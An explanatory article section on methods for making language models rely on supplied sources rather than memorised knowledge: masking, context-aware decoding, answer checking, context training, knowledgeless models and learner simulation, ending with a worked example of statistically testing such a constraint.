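In *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025) tried this on chatbot replies that were supposed to use a supplied fact, such as who wrote a series. They combined masking with two prompts and scored how closely the item named in the reply matched the supplied one, from 0 to 100.

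| Model | Default prompt | Detailed prompt | Default prompt, masked | Detailed prompt, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76.0 | 79.1 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 85.6 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 90.7 |

Masking helped the two larger models more than the detailed prompt did, and it still added 1.3 to 3.0 points when used on top of that prompt. However, the score rises when a reply uses the supplied fact and doesn't count additions. Masking also made these models' replies sound slightly less natural.

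Masking names can lower scores much more on other tasks. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, masked names in eleven benchmarks and tested five models. On RGB, which tests answering from retrieved documents, scores fell by between 22 and 47 percentage points. On several other benchmarks they typically fell by less than 5 points, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, no model did worse. Placeholders that kept different people and places distinct worked much better than a uniform "[REDACTED]". Telling the model that the text was masked made no noticeable difference.

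The collapse on RGB is surprising, since masking should suit this kind of task. One possible cause is inconsistent masking. The tool finds a little over 91% of names, and if it masks a name in the question but misses it in the document, the model can't connect the two. Sheikhi and colleagues had a language model build one table of names and placeholders for each conversation, which can also catch variants such as "RDJ" for Robert Downey Jr. Neither study tested this explanation, but checking the table before a long run takes little effort.

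Masking can also remove information the task needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes. Its estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than its estimates from masked ones. In the researchers' example, a plan to lay off 10,000 people suggests distress at a failing retailer but discipline at a profitable technology firm. After masking, both companies become "FIRM_1" laying off "NUMBER_1" employees.

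Wu and colleagues count all of this as lost information, but under a source limit the two placeholders have different effects. Masking the figure removes information the model is allowed to use, because the figure is part of the source. Masking the company's name helps keep out outside knowledge about the company, which the limit bars. The political scientist should therefore mask organisations but keep crowd sizes. She can also choose placeholders that include permitted facts. Replacing "UNISON" with "Trade union 1", for example, keeps the fact that it is a union. Masking still won't hide everything, because models can often infer from the remaining details whom a text is about.

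Category names can be masked too. Tai and Li rerun the task with every name replaced by a code such as L001 and the definitions unchanged, then compute for each category $k$

$$\Delta_k = F1_k(\text{real name}) - F1_k(\text{code})$$

A large positive difference means that much of the accuracy depended on the name. They use the codes to diagnose this dependence rather than to remove it, which seems right because small models in earlier codebook tests became less accurate with neutral names. Codes also do little to conceal the name if the definition itself begins "A protest is".

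### Decoding that favours the source

Context-aware decoding changes the step at which the model's scores become words. The program runs the model twice for each token, with and without the supplied passage, and combines the two scores for each candidate $y$:

$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with}}(y) - \alpha\,s_{\text{without}}(y)$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength. Suppose an altered passage gives 1971 as the year Ireland became independent. In this example, which uses invented scores, "1922" scores 3 with or without the passage, while "1971" scores 2.5 with it and −1 without it. The model would normally pick "1971" only 38% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "1922" still scores 3 but "1971" rises to 4.25, and its probability becomes 78%.

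Unlike the source limit in the earlier toy example, the decoding method has its largest effect on well-learned facts, because it subtracts more from an answer's score the more probable that answer is without the passage. This is harmful when the model's memory and the passage agree, because the method then penalises the right answer.

*Accept or Repair*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), includes the prompt-only comparison. The researchers tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on both altered and ordinary passages. Each score in the table below is the average of word overlap with the right answer and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the number of tokens processed relative to the plain prompt.

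| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Source limit | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Source limit and context-aware decoding | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Context-aware decoding raised the score on altered passages by more than three times as much as the source limit did, but lowered it by about two points on ordinary passages. In one case, a passage correctly gave a basketball team's longest winning streak as 111 games. The model answered "111" with the plain prompt and "two" with context-aware decoding.

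The method also needs the model's scores for every candidate token. These are easy to get from an open model, but often unavailable to users of commercial models.

### Checking answers and quotations by program

Accept-or-Repair, the last method in the table, avoids most of that damage by first checking the model's plain answer against the passage. It accepts the answer if the same words occur there, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. If they don't, it asks the question again without the passage to get the model's answer from memory. It then generates up to two replacements with decoding methods that favour the passage, and returns the first that occurs in the passage. If none does, it falls back on an answer that fails the check, but rules out the memory answer if the passage favours another.

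The word check caught 99.5% of the answers that repeated the original fact after the researchers had altered the passage. The model's confidence, its check of its own answer, and a separate model's judgment of whether the passage supports the answer each caught only 54% to 55% when they flagged the same number of answers. The word check did so well partly because the alteration had removed the original answer from the passage. In an ordinary document, the remembered answer may appear in another role, as Beyoncé did in the article about Coldplay's halftime show, and the word check would not flag it.

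A variant without special decoding may interest more users. When an answer failed the check, the program asked again with a source limit. This scored 67.9 on altered passages and 75.8 on ordinary ones, compared with 62.5 and 74.6 for the source limit alone, and used 1.56 times as many tokens as the plain prompt. Checking and asking again took a few lines of code and raised the score on altered passages by more than twice as much as the wording of the source limit had. On multiple-choice questions, however, the full method can block the letter of the remembered answer. The variant seems to keep that feature, which not every commercial service offers.

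A label such as PROTEST doesn't occur in the news report, so the political scientist can't check it this way. She can instead require a word-for-word quotation for each condition in her definition, one for the size of the crowd and one for the demand, and have a program search the report for both. If the report never mentions three hundred people, a quotation that includes that figure will fail. The program can only confirm that the words are in the report, so someone still has to judge whether they support the claim. Quotation checks work best against added facts and hardly help against silent influence, because a model influenced by a famous name can still justify its label with genuine quotations.

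### Training models to rely on the supplied text

Developers can also train a model to use supplied text more. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three open models on the same instructions, one with supporting text and one without. On 11 sets of questions that came with supporting text, the versions trained with text scored an average of 5.5 percentage points higher. On the set built from conflicts with common knowledge, the gain was between 11.6 and 21.0 points. In one model, the supplied text received the most attention for 61% of answer tokens after training with text, compared with 24% after training without it.

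The first version did worse on questions without supporting text, so the researchers tried keeping both versions and sending each question to one or the other, depending on whether it came with a text. This averaged 56.7%, compared with 55.6% for the best single model trained on a mixture. The gain is small given that it requires running two models, but someone whose tasks always come with sources needs only the first. The researchers didn't compare either version with a source limit, so we don't know how much of the gain a better prompt could have produced.

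The training examples also need to make the right answer depend on the supplied text, which the single codebooks in the audit by Mishra and colleagues did not do.

### Models that never learned the facts

The most direct way to keep outside knowledge out of an answer is to train the model without it. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on text in which placeholders had replaced most names of people, places, organisations and the like, but numbers and dates remained. For comparison, they trained standard models of the same design on the original text.

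The largest pair had 3 billion parameters. On a test of factual recall without a source, the standard model answered 40.3% of questions correctly and the knowledgeless one 3.8%. When a passage contained the answer, the knowledgeless model did slightly better, scoring 53.9% to the standard model's 50.5% on one well-known set of reading questions.

A further test used two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one standard and one knowledgeless, that could search Wikipedia. When they searched, they had to answer only from the passages they found or decline. On three sets of questions, 14.9% to 21.5% of the standard model's answers were unsupported, compared with 8.6% to 13.2% of the knowledgeless model's, a reduction of about 40%. The knowledgeless model had almost no facts to recall, so its remaining unsupported answers suggest that a good part of such errors in ordinary models does not come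 from outside knowledge.

Converting an existing model is difficult. When the researchers continued training a standard model on masked text, its recall without a source fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for a model trained on masked text from the start. The approach is also untested at the scale of current models, as the largest training set had 20 billion tokens. The researchers had to fine-tune the models for each test.

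Such a model would solve only part of the political scientist's problem. It would know little about Extinction Rebellion, but it would still learn what most people mean by "protest" and "strike", because those are ordinary words rather than names.

Training a model only on text from before a certain date removes a different part of its outside knowledge. Wu and colleagues note that finance researchers have built such models to keep later events out of their predictions. If no later text slips into the training data, the model has no knowledge of what followed, which a prompted cutoff or a recall-based prompt can't achieve. But the model has less text to learn from, and it can still use everything it learned from the earlier text.

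### Predicting a learner instead of playing one

Sometimes it is better to use a model's outside knowledge than to remove it. A model playing a weak pupil has to suppress the right method, but it can use its knowledge of that method if its task is to predict the pupil's mistake. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built on this idea. It summarises a pupil's earlier answers in the third person, then predicts what the pupil can manage on the next question and where an error is likely. A fixed program turns that prediction into limits on the answer, such as "one error at this step, in at most three sentences". The model then writes an answer within those limits.

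In one question, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15 metres a minute. The correct average speed is 12 metres a minute. The system predicted that a certain pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and the real pupil got the question wrong. When the same model played the pupil, it answered 12, even with a profile of the pupil in the prompt.

The table shows accuracy on a Brazilian school-leaving exam in science, with the real students divided into thirds by their results. All the methods used the same underlying model.

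| Students | Real (%) | Role only (%) | Role with written limits (%) | Role with profile (%) | HACHIMI-II (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 22 | 83 | 81 | 78 | 15 |
| Middle third | 39 | 83 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| Strongest third | 61 | 83 | 83 | 82 | 68 |

The written limits in the fourth column, which restricted the knowledge, depth of reasoning and confidence that the simulated student could show, made almost no difference. When the researchers removed the step that predicts the student's state, HACHIMI-II's average rose from 38% to 80%, so the prediction seems to account for most of the reduction. Role-play can also make a model score too low. On a set of primary-school mathematics questions, the simulated pupils got about 50% right and the real ones 83%.

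In real tutoring conversations from Khan Academy, HACHIMI-II matched 56.5% of the students' errors by type, compared with 11.0% for the best role-play method. But its reported scores imply that only about a quarter of the errors it produced matched a real one. It also needs a record of each learner.

Training a model on real records has a larger effect but requires more records. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 30 chess players. The simulators matched the players' actual moves 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was prompted to play as the same people. Each simulator required 1,000 examples from its player, plus 100,000 from other players.

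A company could take the same approach to the shopper who has never heard of its product, by showing the model how real people rated other unfamiliar products and having it predict the next rating. This is untested, and the predictions might still reflect what the model knows about the product.

### How to test a constraint on one task

The gains above vary so much between models and tasks that a user can't assume they will get the same ones. Testing the constraint on their own task takes perhaps a few hundred cases and the exact prompt they plan to run.

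The test starts with a run that leaves out the sources. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes such a run to estimate how many questions a model can answer from memory alone. The political scientist would send each report several times with the word PROTEST but no definition, and note which labels stay the same. She should rely on these labels rather than on the model's statements about its knowledge.

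Next, she alters the source so that the right answer changes. Two versions of her definition might be identical except that one excludes strikes and the other includes them. The changes should be plausible, because the source limit in the grading experiments worked much better against absurd references than against believable ones. She also needs cases where the source agrees with the model's memory. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a test set of such cases, made by putting the model's own answer into the passage. Without them, she might choose a measure that improves answers in the altered cases but worsens them in the others.

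She then runs every case with and without the constraint and changes nothing else. If she wants to try several wordings or add masking, she should choose the best version on one set of cases and measure it on another, much as Tai and Li do when they revise codebooks. A wording chosen because it did best on certain cases will tend to look better on them than it really is.

To test a constraint on a rating task, researchers can use invented counterparts of real items instead of altered sources, as in the study of unfamiliar products, and report results separately for favourable and unfavourable items. For borderline labels, they can replace an organisation's name.

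Finally, some cases should lack a fact that the answer requires. The political scientist can delete every mention of crowd size and see whether the model answers INDETERMINATE.

### A worked example

Suppose she tests three groups of 100 reports, with the following results. All the figures are invented.

| Reports | Outcome | No source limit | Source limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes, excluded by the definition | Follows memory | 40 | 12 |
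| | Follows the definition | 56 | 80 |
| | Needless INDETERMINATE | 4 | 8 |
| Ordinary reports | Correct | 96 | 90 |
| | Wrong label | 2 | 2 |
| | Needless INDETERMINATE | 2 | 8 |
| Crowd size deleted | Correctly INDETERMINATE | 45 | 88 |
| | Other label | 55 | 12 |

On the strikes, the source limit reduces overrides by

$$\frac{40 - 12}{40} = 70\%$$

The remaining rate is 12%, but another 100 reports would probably give a slightly different number. A standard 95% interval for a share $p$ observed in $n$ cases, the Wilson interval, is

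$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $p = 0.12$ and $n = 100$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%. The political scientist can be confident that the limit helps and that some problem remains, but can't tell where in that range the share of affected strikes falls.

A perfect result would leave some doubt too. If the true override rate were $p$, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent cases would be $(1-p)^{100}$. That chance falls to 5% when

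$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

so zero failures in 100 cases are still compatible with a rate of nearly 3%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, she would need about 300 cases without a failure. Running the same 100 reports three times doesn't count as 300 cases, because the model is likely to fail on the same reports again.

In a test of this size, a small difference between two wordings is weak evidence that one is better. Suppose a second wording gives 8 overrides instead of 12 because seven reports improved and three got worse. If the wordings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

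The intervals also apply only to reports like those tested. If she wrote all 100 strike reports herself, or picked the most obvious ones, the real rate could lie well outside the intervals.

### What obedience costs

Suppose she has 5,000 reports, all containing the facts her definition requires, and 250 of them are strikes. On the same invented figures, the source limit would cut overrides from 100 to 30 but raise needless INDETERMINATE labels from 105 to 400. Most of the increase would be on ordinary reports, where the rate goes from 2% to 8%. She would avoid 70 wrong labels but have 295 more reports to code by hand.

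That trade-off may suit her, because she can easily find the INDETERMINATE labels, whereas wrong labels look like any others. It may not suit a help desk that has to answer customers at once. A single accuracy score would not show the trade-off, because in this example the limit lowers the overall share of correct labels even though it removes most of the overrides.

A model that obeys the instruction will also follow a source that is wrong. If someone typed "at least one hundred people" instead of "at least ten", a fully compliant model would wrongly exclude protests of 10 to 99 people without comment. A tax office that supplied last year's rules by mistake would get answers based on those rules. The checks described above would not catch these errors, because they only test whether an answer matches the source.

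A user can plant a few such errors in the test and decide beforehand what the model should do with them. The model could apply the source as written and flag any apparent mistake in a separate field. But asking for the flag encourages the model to recall what it knows, which led some judges to override the reference when they reasoned step by step. It may be safer to ask for the flag in a second request, after the model has given its label.
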